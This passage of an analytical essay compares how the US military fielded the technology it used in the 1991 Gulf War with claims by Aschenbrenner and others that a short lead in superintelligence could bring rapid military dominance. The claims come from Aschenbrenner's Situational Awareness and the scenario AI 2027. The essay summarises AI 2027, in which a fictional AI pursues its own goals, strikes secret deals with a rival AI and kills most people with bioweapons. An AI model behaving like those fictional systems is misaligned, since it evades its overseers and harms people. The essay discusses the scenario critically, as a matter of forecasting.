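*Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), an unsigned blog post that disagrees with Press, summarises his reasoning. Press looked at five ways bombing might have crippled the Iraqi army: destroying its vehicles, stopping its movements, breaking its communications, cutting off its supplies and ruining its morale. He concluded that the bombing had not done critical damage in any of these ways.

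The post replies that losing about 40 per cent of its armour is serious for any army, especially one already outclassed. It adds that Baghdad announced its withdrawal from Kuwait at the end of the second day of the ground offensive, before the big battles with the Guard. By then the front-line conscript infantry, which the bombing had hit hardest, had collapsed. This is a fair objection to the idea that bombing hardly mattered, but nobody knows how hard the conscripts would have fought if they had not been bombed, and Biddle suspects that they never wanted to fight at all.

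Press is more convincing when he argues that air power was not sufficient. The Guard and some of the army's armoured divisions were still fighting after 38 days of bombing, and ground troops had to defeat them. It is harder to judge whether air power was necessary, because the coalition never fought a large ground battle without it. Control of the sky let the coalition move two corps west in secret. In Biddle's simulation, a force without thermal sights lost 16 vehicles when it had air supremacy and 40 when it did not.

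If Press is right, tanks also deserve much of the credit given to aircraft technology. The M1's gun, armour and thermal sight were not part of the combination of stealth, precision weapons and reconnaissance that Perry had described. That combination would explain less of the ground victory than American technology as a whole does, although GPS did help the columns navigate the desert.

### How American forces became more skilled

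The skill that Biddle's explanation relies on also took years to build. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and the all-volunteer force struggled at first to attract good recruits. In 1980 only about half of the Army's recruits had finished high school. Higher pay and better recruiting raised the share to about nine in ten by the late 1980s.

The Air Force held its first Red Flag exercise in Nevada in November 1975. Its studies of Vietnam had found that pilots ran the greatest risk in their first ten or so combat missions, so Red Flag let crews fly realistic practice missions against instructors who used Soviet tactics. In the Gulf War, airmen did not fight quite as they had trained, and they largely improvised methods such as tank plinking. Andrews (1998), in *Airpower against an Army*, credits the initiative they had learned in such training, on ranges and in classrooms, for how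 well they adapted.

The Army's equivalent is the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, activated in October 1980. Visiting battalions fight a permanent opposing force that uses Soviet methods. Lasers and sensors record who has hit whom, and instructors take the unit through its mistakes. The visitors usually lose. Biddle notes that American units with M1 tanks regularly lost there to opponents simulating the T-72, the tank that the Guard used badly in 1991. He takes this as evidence that equipment alone does not win battles. The comparison is a little unfair to the visitors, since the opposing force fights on the same ground all year.

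In August 1982 the Army adopted a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, to replace the 1976 one that Lind had criticised for neglecting the second wave of Soviet armour. Under it, commanders were to seize the initiative and attack the enemy's rear echelons at the same time as the front. The doctrine fits the ground offensive of 1991 better than the air campaign. The standing plan that commanders rehearsed in 1990 followed AirLand Battle thinking, according to *The Strategy of Desert Storm* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In that plan, aircraft were to delay an invader until American ground forces arrived, and strikes across the border came last, whereas in the actual war they came first.

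The last major reform was the Goldwater-Nichols Act of October 1986. The services had coordinated poorly during the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 and the invasion of Grenada in 1983. The act gave each regional commander clear authority over the forces of all the services in his region. Schwarzkopf therefore commanded every American unit in the Gulf, and a single Air Force general under him planned the air campaign.

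### Advantages that a stronger enemy would have denied

The coalition outnumbered the Iraqis. During the war, American headquarters estimated that Iraq had 547,000 troops in and around Kuwait. The Air Force survey later put the number at 200,000 to 220,000 just before the ground offensive, just over a quarter of the coalition's total. But the coalition's larger numbers cannot explain the most lopsided battles, because the two sides were about equal at Medina Ridge, and the attacking coalition force was the smaller one at 73 Easting.

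Iraq's air defences were also weaker than they looked. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* counts 58 missile batteries, which could only thinly cover Iraq's most important targets. Iraq had designed the network to stop attacks from Iran and Israel, but the coalition came mainly from the south.

The coalition had more than five months to prepare, and Iraq did not attack the troops and equipment arriving through Saudi Arabia's modern ports and airfields. Press adds that Iraq chose a bad time to invade Kuwait. The Cold War was ending, so the United States could spare an entire corps from Germany, and Moscow did not come to Iraq's aid. The open desert let crews use their sights and guns at long range. According to *Lessons of the Gulf War*, historically minded people in Britain struggled to think of a conventional war in which the odds had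 so favoured their own side from the start.

Biddle thought a victory like this could happen again. Many armies have been no more skilled than Iraq's, and he expected the United States to beat such an army with few losses, even on different terrain. He doubted that it could do the same against a skilled enemy.

### What 1991 can show about a technology gap

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*, American military leaders presented the Gulf War as a model for the future. Air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo later strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its aims largely from the air. But Malkasian points out in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that substantial local ground forces were also fighting in both places.

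The Gulf War is poor evidence that a technology gap, whether in stealth or AI, wins wars by itself, because the coalition had nearly every other advantage too. In his reply to Press, Biddle goes further. He suspects that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. If he is right, the coalition needed weapons powerful enough to punish mistakes and an enemy who made many more mistakes than it did, but it didn't need a technical lead over Iraq. None of the runs he reports gave the Iraqis American equipment, so this remains a suspicion.

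He also limits his conclusions to the technology of 1991 and accepts that future weapons could change how battles work. A weapon that could find a well-hidden tank, for instance, would remove the main protection that skilled defenders rely on in his account.

Finally, Iraq was a regional power without nuclear weapons. It had chemical weapons but did not use them, and the coalition could bomb Baghdad for six weeks without putting Washington or London at risk. A nuclear-armed great power could threaten to destroy its attacker's cities even while its army was losing. The attacker would have to weigh that risk before starting a war, however good its conventional weapons were.

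## Where the two decades went

The United States had been working for a long time on the technology it used in the 1991 war, however much that technology contributed to the victory. The table gives four dates for each of five systems, with the number of calendar years since the previous date in brackets.

| System | First concept | Working demonstration | First unit ready | Full force | State in January 1991 |
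|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | 1962 | January 1967 (5) | May 1968 (1) | Not by 1991 (over 22) | In combat use, but few aircraft could mark targets |
| F-117 | 1974 | December 1977 (3) | October 1983 (6) | July 1990 (7) | Complete fleet |
| JSTARS | 1975 | By 1982 (7) | December 1997 (15) | 2005 (8) | Two test aircraft |
| ATACMS | 1975 | December 1982 (7) | August 1990 (8) | Never, in the anti-tank version | First unit in Saudi Arabia, with unguided bomblets |
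| GPS | 1973 | February 1978 (5) | December 1993 (15) | April 1995 (2) | 16 of 24 satellites |

Some of these dates are debatable. The laser-guided bomb had no clear date of initial operational capability, so the table uses its first combat trials. For ATACMS, it uses the month the Army sent its first unit to the Gulf. ArmsNet, an online weapons database, gives 1989, but even low-rate production began only in January of that year.

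The table dates the demonstration of GPS to the first satellite launch, but the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems* describes a test of the method in 1972, before any GPS satellites existed. Engineers put transmitters on the ground and in balloons, and flew receivers overhead in aircraft. The same history traces GPS to two projects that began in 1963 and 1964, a decade before the Pentagon approved it.

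In four of the five cases, going from demonstration to a first equipped unit took longer than going from idea to demonstration. The median was five years to demonstrate a system and another eight to equip a first unit. All five programmes survived, so a sample that included cancelled projects would look worse.

### When to start and stop the clock

The F-117 took just under five years from the development contract to the first unit, nine from Myers's proposal to the first unit, and sixteen from the proposal to the last aircraft.

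The finishing date is uncertain partly because officials decide when to declare a system ready. The Air Force declared the F-117 ready before finishing many of the planned tests. It did not declare JSTARS ready until 18 December 1997, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (1998), almost seven years after the test aircraft had flown every night of the Gulf War.

The best measure of how quickly an invention changes the balance between two armies is fielding time, the time from a working demonstration to a force equipped and trained in useful numbers. The F-117's fielding time was between six and thirteen years, depending on how many of the 59 aircraft a commander needed. Crews took the laser-guided bomb into combat 16 months after it destroyed a test target, but 24 years after that test, most American attack aircraft still could not guide one without help.

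A weapon that combines several systems is not complete until the last of them is ready. The Army had Assault Breaker's missile in 1990, the Air Force declared its radar ready in 1997, and the Army received a few missiles with homing submunitions in 2002. Even then the radar could not steer the missile. The military never fielded the complete system, so averaging the dates of its parts would give a misleading fielding date.

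### Six causes of delay

The delays had at least six causes. They often overlapped, so it is impossible to divide the years neatly between them.

The main problem for homing submunitions was unsolved technology. Van Atta and colleagues distinguish precise weapons, which can hit a target accurately, from smart ones, which can also find it. The United States had precise weapons by 1968. The submunitions that hit parked tanks in 1982 were a first step towards smart ones, but engineers still had to turn them into usable weapons. Hidden targets were harder still. DARPA began a Smart Weapons Program in 1985, and in its second phase tried to find targets up to half covered by camouflage or trees. In 2003 Van Atta and colleagues still described such weapons as an "unfilled prospect".

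A shortage of money delayed GPS, though how officials divided the defence budget seems to have mattered more than its size. GPS lost a large part of its planned budget in 1979, even though DARPA's budget was close to doubling at the time. Defence spending grew in President Carter's last years and much faster in Reagan's first term, yet the Air Force tried to cancel GPS in 1982. By contrast, Brown had protected the F-117's funding, and that aircraft programme survived a steep rise in costs. GPS eventually cost around $10 billion over two decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*.

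JSTARS and ATACMS also gained little from the first years of the Reagan build-up, because the services had not agreed on what to build. ATACMS is the clearest case of service resistance. Missilery.info's *Chronology of ATACMS complex creation and modernization* dates the proposal for a successor to the Lance missile to March 1980. By July 1981 officials worried that the Army and the Air Force were developing two similar weapons. The Pentagon merged the projects in June 1982, but in May 1984, four years after the original proposal, the services agreed to separate them again and each build its own weapon.

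DARPA often had trouble handing over the technology it developed. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a study that DARPA paid for, found that solutions to national problems were generally harder to hand over than products for a single customer. The agency's programme managers also changed often, which made handovers harder still. The histories of the F-117, which had one customer, and Assault Breaker, which had two, fit the finding about customers.

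Production took up nearly seven years of the F-117's history, from the first unit to the last aircraft. The slow pace was probably in part a choice, since the Air Force at first ordered only 20.

JSTARS still had testing problems after the war. The Pentagon had scheduled the main operational test for November 1995, but it needed the aircraft over Bosnia. According to Microwave Journal's *News from Washington*, officials delayed the test and evaluated the system during that deployment instead. Monitoring a peace agreement could not show how well JSTARS would work in a major war. GAO reported that the Pentagon's test director would vouch for it only in "operations other than war" and found it unsuitable as tested. The Pentagon approved full production anyway, which GAO called "premature and risky" in the title of its *Tactical Intelligence* report (1997).

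According to FlightGlobal, the testers acknowledged that JSTARS had been useful in Desert Storm but wrote that it had not yet demonstrated many of the capabilities the Pentagon required. Both judgements can be right, because Grumman's engineers had kept the equipment working in 1991, and the test was meant to show whether the Air Force could keep it working without them.

Training held back JSTARS too, because the services had to teach 70 new operators to use its consoles in the few weeks before the war. Training a whole army takes longer. The US Army needed most of the 1980s to raise the standard of its recruits and units.

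Chance also played a part, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger delayed GPS by about two years. The homing submunitions were the nearest case in Perry's plan of a weapon held up because its technology did not yet work. By 1978, engineers had shown that the basic ideas behind the F-117 and GPS worked. Most of the remaining time went into making the equipment dependable, paying for it, and building enough of it.

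### A new bomb in a few weeks

The GBU-28, a laser-guided bomb for attacking deep bunkers, was the main exception. Some Iraqi command bunkers had survived direct hits from the BLU-109, the Air Force's best bomb for the purpose. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that commanders wanted a bomb that could go through 100 feet of earth and 20 feet of reinforced concrete.

Kopp (2005), in *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster*, follows the bomb's development almost day by day. Engineers at Eglin Air Force Base had been considering options since October 1990. Their 11 ideas included a hypersonic drone and a pilotless airliner, but none could be ready by mid-January. After the bombing began, they narrowed the list to three, which would have taken four to 20 weeks.

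The hardest part was finding a tube strong enough for the bomb's body. A former Army officer who worked for Lockheed remembered that the Army had a stock of old eight-inch howitzer barrels. Their steel was very similar to the BLU-109's.

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January | The Air Force asks the Army for gun barrels |
| 14 February | A senior Air Force commander approves the bomb |
| 16 February | The first two bomb bodies leave for Eglin |
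| 20 February | Texas Instruments delivers the first modified guidance units |
| 24 February | A test bomb buries itself more than 100 feet deep in the Nevada desert |
| 26 February | A second bomb, on a rocket sled, breaks through 22 feet of reinforced concrete |
| 27 February | Two F-111Fs attack a bunker near Baghdad; the first bomb misses and the second hits |

The engineers saved much of this time by testing very little. They dropped this bomb once in testing, while Air Force bombs usually go through about 30 test drops. Texas Instruments finished its wind-tunnel and simulation work in less than a week, although it normally took 18 to 24 months, according to Stars and Stripes (1991). The company ran only the tests it needed to learn how the bomb would fly.

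They also had to invent very little. The nosecones came from the BLU-109 production line. The guidance unit was an existing Paveway III model with new control software, because the longer, heavier bomb flew differently. Texas Instruments brought back the team that had designed the unit. The Air Force could use Lockheed's existing contract for work on bombs against hard targets instead of starting a new one. The test range still had concrete targets and digging equipment from trials of the F-117's bomb, and the F-111F crews already knew how to aim with Pave Tack.

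Watervliet Arsenal in New York supplied another scarce resource, machinists who specialised in gun barrels. They worked around the clock to cut and bore the tubes. According to an Army account, *Twenty-three days...a point in time* (Snyder, 2011), the arsenal had begun sending out redundancy notices in August 1990, but its commander cancelled the job cuts after Iraq invaded Kuwait. If the crisis had come a year later, some of those machinists might have been gone.

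Kopp is certain that the GBU-28 had the shortest development of any production weapon in modern military history, and counts two weeks from the decision to the attack. The attack also came 33 days after the request for barrels, four months after Eglin began its study, and nearly 25 years after Texas Instruments dropped its first laser-guided bomb. By the end of the war the Air Force had used two GBU-28s on one target. It completed the testing, certified the software and built up a proper stock in the months that followed. The GBU-28 therefore shows that a weapon can be developed very quickly, but not that a whole force can be equipped in weeks.

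Other quick successes in the war relied on earlier work. The Pentagon could buy thousands of GPS receivers because companies already made them for civilians, and F-111F crews could start hunting tanks because they already had infrared cameras and guided bombs.

### Whether peace explains the delay

The GBU-28 suggests that this history may be a poor guide. The United States fought no major war between Vietnam and the Gulf, so the services had time to argue and put off purchases. They might have moved much faster in a war, or in a race they feared losing.

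This is partly true. The GBU-28's engineers skipped tests and paperwork that they would have had to complete in peacetime. But the laser-guided bomb was also a wartime programme, and the war did more to speed up its first use than to spread it through the Air Force. The Air Force took it from the first test drop to combat in 22 months. Four years later, with the war still on, it had equipped only one wing with the bombs. The halt in bombing North Vietnam explains part of this, but the Air Force had plenty of other targets in those years.

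DARPA's Thirsty Warrior was a less successful Gulf War rush programme, started when aircraft could not find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. It aimed to build a cruise missile that could search for hidden targets and attack them by itself. According to Van Atta and colleagues, it had high-level support despite its cost, but interest faded quickly after the war. Unlike the GBU-28's engineers, Thirsty Warrior's could not take the most important part from an existing production line. A longer war might have given them time to finish, so this is only modest evidence that urgency cannot replace missing technology.

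The GBU-28 is also better known than the projects that came too late for the war. *How TTR Helped the Air Force Ready a New Bomb* (Sandia Lab News, 1991) says the crisis set off many developments, but only the fastest produced results before the fighting ended.

Perry treated the F-117 as urgent even in peacetime, and it still took almost five years from the contract to the first operational unit. It is probably a better guide than the GBU-28 to how fast the United States could have fielded a completely new aircraft in the 1980s, although a country fighting for its survival might have accepted more risk.

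### What the Soviet Union did meanwhile

A slow build-up gives a rival time to respond, and Soviet officers had noticed the American programme more than a decade before Desert Storm. In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defence, told Manea (2018) that the Soviets held a large war game in 1979 to see what would happen if NATO could hit each wave of their armour with long-range guided weapons. The game suggested that NATO could break up the attack before Soviet forces got through its line, without using nuclear weapons.

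Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1982 about an emerging "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors, command posts and guided weapons that could find a distant target and quickly hit it. According to Work, Ogarkov said in 1984 that such networks could do roughly as much damage on the battlefield as tactical nuclear weapons. Soviet theorists called the change a "military-technical revolution".

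The defence analyst Shawn Brimley argues in War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes* that Soviet military leaders understood all this sooner than American ones. Work agrees, and thinks most American strategists saw it only after Desert Storm. Perry was an exception, since he had described much the same combination to the Senate in 1978. Soviet planners had a strong reason to take it seriously, because their plan for a war in Europe depended on the massed columns that these weapons were meant to destroy.

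Work's account warrants some caution. He led the Pentagon's effort to develop a third offset strategy, so he had reason to present the second as a success. He also says that Perry gave Assault Breaker to DARPA in 1976, before Perry took office. He cites no Soviet documents for his claim that the General Staff came to believe an invasion would probably fail. Van Atta and colleagues do provide some independent support, citing William Odom's history of the Soviet military to report that Soviet forces practised ways of overcoming such weapons.

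If Work is right, Assault Breaker helped deter the Soviet Union even though NATO never fielded it. Soviet planners apparently took the White Sands tests as a sign of what NATO would soon have. They expected it too early, since the Army did not receive a missile with homing submunitions until after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The Soviet Union recognised the idea, but copying it required small, reliable electronics and a great deal of software. Perry had favoured guided weapons partly because he believed the United States had a lasting advantage in this technology. The United States also restricted exports to keep the technology from the Soviet Union, and Brimley counts these restrictions as one of the strategy's two key components.

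It is hard to tell how much the export controls contributed. The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev's theory before the United States did but never put a stealth aircraft into service, which suggests that its main difficulty was designing and producing complete systems.

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, so nobody knows how long it would have needed to catch up. Russia and China carried on the effort. By 2018, 27 years after Desert Storm, Work thought both had reached rough parity with the United States in guided weapons and the networks that direct them, but only near their own territory. The United States took 15 years to get JSTARS from demonstration to first unit and still stayed ahead, because its rivals took even longer.

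## The claim that a small AI lead brings quick military dominance

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to upset the military balance much faster than guided weapons did. They argue that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could dominate its rivals within a few years, even with a lead of only months. The best-known version of this argument uses the Gulf War as its main historical example.

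### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will arrive by about the end of the decade. He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing new weapons day and night, and expects that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it.

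He cites 1991 to show that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, he writes, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. He gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes the result to guided weapons, early stealth, and better sensors, tank sights, fighter aircraft and reconnaissance.

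Aschenbrenner then claims that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He suggests that superintelligence could speed up research enough to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or at least ten years of progress per year. At that minimum rate, a lead of two or three years would become a technology gap of 20 to 30 years, the same as his figure for 1991.

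He also thinks a lead of "mere months" might be decisive if AI improves quickly enough, because the first superintelligences, even before they were widely deployed, could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. With a lead of a couple of years, he thinks a country could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

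Aschenbrenner's casualty figure is close to Biddle's count of 240 coalition dead, and the difference may come from accidents. But he is wrong about the size of the armies, because the coalition had well over three times as many troops as Iraq had in and around Kuwait. His 100 hours leave out the 38 days of bombing that came first. He also credits only technology, although Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting suggests that Iraqi mistakes mattered.

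Aschenbrenner does not explain how he arrived at the figure of 20 to 30 years, and it is difficult to check. Iraq bought its main weapons abroad and was not trying to develop stealth aircraft. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the two never fought. So the war shows what happened when an army with advanced weapons fought one whose country had not been competing to develop them.

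His other examples have the same limitation. He mentions Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, and the interception of almost all the 300 missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024. In both cases the better-armed side already had its weapons. Local allies also made up most of Cortés's army.

### The military timeline in *AI 2027*

The detail about Cortés comes from a footnote in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario that describes the following few years almost month by month. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its own research and races a Chinese company, DeepCent.

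In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon buys more of OpenBrain's AI in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the work. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and leaders in both countries have concluded that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow".

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on despite signs that its AI is pursuing its own goals. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to build a safer AI.

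| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | | OpenBrain starts converting car factories to make robots |
| April–May 2028 | | Superintelligence arrives, and a small robot army exists a month later |
| Mid-2028 | AI is far beyond human experts in every field, and both countries set up special zones for new factories | The US and China agree a treaty |
| End of 2028 | The American zones make a million robots a month | |
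| 2029 | Both countries have large numbers of new weapons, then agree to stop | |

The scenario therefore allows roughly a year or less between superintelligence and a changed military balance. But the United States doesn't defeat China in a war in either ending. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027, yet China still has a new arsenal by 2029. In the slowdown ending, the American AI gets a better bargain in secret talks with the Chinese AI because the United States is in a stronger position. The plot depends on AIs that would rather make deals than fight, so it gives little evidence about who would have won a war.

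The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, added a note in November 2025 clarifying that 2027 was its single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. It updated its forecasting model that December, and in August 2026 it added more methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding. A later start for the race would not by itself change how long either country needed to arm.

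Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, makes the claim more bluntly. It says superintelligence would be a decisive advantage "in the same sense as nukes", and gives the example of a three-month American lead. A rival that foresaw this might attack first, perhaps by bombing American data centres. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* also expects AI to make military dominance possible, through drone swarms, cyber weapons or something not yet imagined, and to upend nuclear deterrence.

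### The argument step by step

The argument needs at least six premises, though none of these works lists them all. The Gulf War is relevant to only some of them.

1. **A country builds superintelligence.** The war has no bearing on this.
2. **It does so months or years before its main rival.** The war has no bearing on this either.
3. **The AI speeds up weapons research so much that a short lead produces a technology gap of decades.** The war offers no support. Human researchers created the gap of 1991 at an ordinary pace.
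4. **The leading country equips and trains a force with the new weapons before its rival catches up.** The record mostly counts against this, since American forces needed many years to field each system. They did stay ahead, but only because their rivals were slower still.
5. **A force with much more advanced weapons wins quickly and with few losses.** The war supports this in part. The coalition did win that way, but it also had better-trained troops, greater numbers and months to prepare.
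6. **It could do the same to a great power with nuclear weapons.** The war gives no support, because Iraq had none. The coalition also failed to stop Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a country trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to find every mobile launcher.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show that better weapons win. But his conclusion depends just as much on how quickly AI could design new weapons, factories could build them, and armed forces could adopt them.

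A military can take much longer to adopt a technology than to design it. The stealth demonstrator Have Blue gave the United States a very large technological lead in 1977, but the Air Force had no stealth unit ready for war until almost six years later.

### A simple model of a lead

The following model is a deliberate simplification and doesn't come from any of the works discussed here. Suppose two rivals each need T years to equip their forces with a new generation of weapons, and both do so at an even pace. One of them starts L years before the other. After t years, the leader has t/T of its full force and the rival has (t − L)/T. While both are still building, the leader's advantage is

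t/T − (t − L)/T = L/T

The advantage grows during the head start, stays at L/T until the leader has finished, and then shrinks to nothing as the rival completes its own force. It never exceeds L/T of a full force. (If L is longer than T, the limit is simply the full force.)

Suppose one country has a one-year lead over its rival. If equipping a force takes ten years, the leader is a tenth of a force ahead after the first year. It keeps that margin through year ten, and the rival catches up by the end of year eleven. If equipping a force takes only one year, the leader's force is fully equipped at the end of that year, before the rival has equipped any of its own.

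| Lead | Largest advantage if T is 10 years | If T is 5 years | If T is 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 year | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 3 years | 30% | 60% | 100% |

So the same lead can be almost worthless or overwhelming, depending on the fielding time. Faster fielding also shortens the total time the leader is ahead, because the rival completes its own force sooner. But it lengthens the period when the leader has a complete force and the rival has none. With a one-year lead and a one-year fielding time, that period lasts only a moment, because the rival starts receiving weapons just as the leader completes its force. With a six-month fielding time, it lasts six months.

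A leader in that position would be under pressure to act before the chance passed. Astral Codex Ten compares it to 1947, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while no other country had atomic bombs, though the United States did not attack.

The model measures the quantity of weapons, not how useful a tenth of a force would be. A tenth might be enough for some purposes, such as the surprise raids for which the Air Force ordered its first 20 F-117s. *AI 2027* guesses that a few thousand undersea drones could follow all of an enemy's nuclear submarines. But a country trying to disarm a nuclear power would need almost all of its force in place at once, because a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities.

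New weapons also rarely arrive at an even pace. Lockheed delivered the first F-117 almost five years after Have Blue flew, and deliveries then took another eight years. A rival one year behind on the same schedule would have been about seven aircraft short, or 12 per cent of the fleet. The simple formula gives 8 per cent because it spreads deliveries over the whole period. If all the weapons arrived on the last day, the leader would have a complete force and the rival would have none for L years, even if the lead was short and development took a long time.

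### When the two sides build at different speeds

The model's least realistic assumption is that both sides build at the same pace. Suppose the leader starts one year early and needs five years, while the rival needs ten. When the leader finishes, the rival has 40 per cent of its force, so the leader's advantage is 60 per cent. Without the head start it would still be 50 per cent, so most of the advantage comes from building faster.

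A faster rival can also overtake the leader. If the leader needs ten years to build its force and the rival needs five, a one-year head start is gone by the end of the second year, when each has built a fifth of its force. By the end of the sixth year, the rival has finished and the leader has built only 60 per cent.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* imagines something similar. In one branch, China takes a small lead by making more computing power and robots than the United States. After about a year of mutual sabotage, the two countries fight a war mainly with drones and robots, and China wins because its industry has grown faster. The scenario is fictional but reasonable. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in the past decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

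The pace might also keep increasing, because robots can help build more robot factories. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully self-sufficient robot economy would at first take about a year to double. If two rivals' forces both grow at that rate, the leader's force stays 2^(L/D) times as large as the rival's, where L is the length of the lead and D is the doubling time. A one-year lead then means twice as many weapons, and a three-month lead means about 19 per cent more. If forces doubled every month, a three-month lead would mean eight times as many.

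The lead may shrink or grow. Aschenbrenner warns that American AI companies are so badly protected that China could steal their key methods, and in *AI 2027* Chinese agents do steal one of OpenBrain's systems. But the lead later widens in that scenario, because AI speeds up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and only tenfold at its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

Very fast research would also make the leader's weapons outdated sooner. If designs advanced by ten years' worth every year, a weapon that took three years to produce would be 30 years behind the newest designs when troops received it. The leader could start production early and accept an older design, or wait for a better one and lose some of its head start. A rival that started later could skip the early designs.

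### What the critics dispute

Biddle's work on the 1991 Gulf War, written almost three decades before Aschenbrenner's essay, is still the most direct challenge to using the war as proof of what technology can do. Aschenbrenner's critics mostly attack other parts of his argument.

*The AI guys meet national security*, an essay from June 2024, objects that he imagines a "political singularity", a sudden change after which America's polarised politics and slow regulators no longer matter. Building data centres and power stations on the scale he expects would require permits, environmental approval and political support. The same objection applies to weapons factories, and it fits the history of JSTARS and ATACMS, which both lost years to disputes between the armed services.

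*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he had expected. This is a reason to trust him less on how quickly a government would reorganise its armed forces than on how quickly AI would improve.

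Others doubt that AI will advance as he expects. Kannegieter (2024) questions the assumptions behind his 2027 date for human-level AI. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* agrees that AI will soon outsmart people and start improving itself, but doubts that extremely rapid progress in science and technology will follow. If it does not, a one-year lead in AI might produce only a small technology gap, and the time needed to field new technology would hardly matter.

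In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that rapid progress would help defenders too. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replies that a world that advanced could also install countermeasures everywhere, such as constant genetic sequencing to detect new viruses early.

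He was writing about an AI attacking humanity, so his point applies only partly to two rival countries. If AI shortens fielding time equally for both, the leader's peak advantage in the model is larger but ends sooner. The rival benefits only if defences are quicker to build than the weapons they stop, or if it can build those defences with less advanced AI.

Military dominance may also matter less than these writers suggest. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021 without defeating them. Governments usually fight for limited aims and accept only limited losses and expense. This objection is weaker for a war between great powers, which might use everything they had.

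### The defenders' answer

One could reply to the history of the 1970s and 1980s that AI would shorten fielding time itself. Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow this down. He thinks developing robots might cause "a few years of delay", because engineers would have to test them in the real world and build the first ones before robots could build factories. After that, he expects robot factories to multiply rapidly and outproduce any rival.

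Even by his own estimate, the delay is about as long as the lead. If both countries needed three years to equip their forces at an even pace, a country with a one-year lead would never be ahead by more than a third of a full force. He could answer that the first superintelligences could do serious damage without robots, since software can be copied quickly and hacking requires no new factories.

*AI 2027* is more specific about how AI would save time. In its scenario, governments waive the usual rules in the special zones, and AI designs the machines, tracks every supplier, and tells each worker through a phone or smart glasses which part to install and where. The paper assumes that factories would convert to the new products about five times faster than American industry converted to war production in the Second World War. It calls this a reasonable guess but a very uncertain one.

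The comparison covers factories, which are only one part of fielding a weapon. If AI sped up everything by the same factor, including testing and training, the twelve and a half years between Have Blue's first flight and the last F-117 would shrink to two and a half. By the simple formula, a one-year lead would then be worth at most 40 per cent of a full force, and a three-month lead at most 10 per cent. For a three-month lead to give one country a full force while the other had none, both would have to equip themselves in three months, about 50 times faster than the Air Force acquired its F-117s.

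## Which of the delays advanced AI could shorten

The Pentagon now takes about twice as long to field a major weapon as it took to field the F-117. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that have reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months from programme start. Another 17 that have yet to reach it are expected to take 149 months. The F-117 took 59 months from the development contract.

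The 149-month average will probably rise. It leaves out six programmes, most of them long delayed, that have not set a new date. GAO also found eight programmes that had postponed tests or other steps without officially moving their final date.

AI can shorten these times only by speeding up the stages that take the longest. If the stages last t₁, t₂ and so on, and AI makes each of them s₁, s₂ and so on times faster, the total becomes

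T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

Suppose design takes a fifth of an 11-year programme. If AI made design ten times faster and changed nothing else, the programme would still take about nine years. The stages of real programmes overlap, so this is only a rough guide.

### Design and testing

Design looks like the easiest stage to speed up, because engineers spend much of it doing calculations and comparing designs. Lockheed's ECHO I program did some of this work for the F-117's designers in 1975. AI that matched good engineers could compare many more designs and also write the weapon's software.

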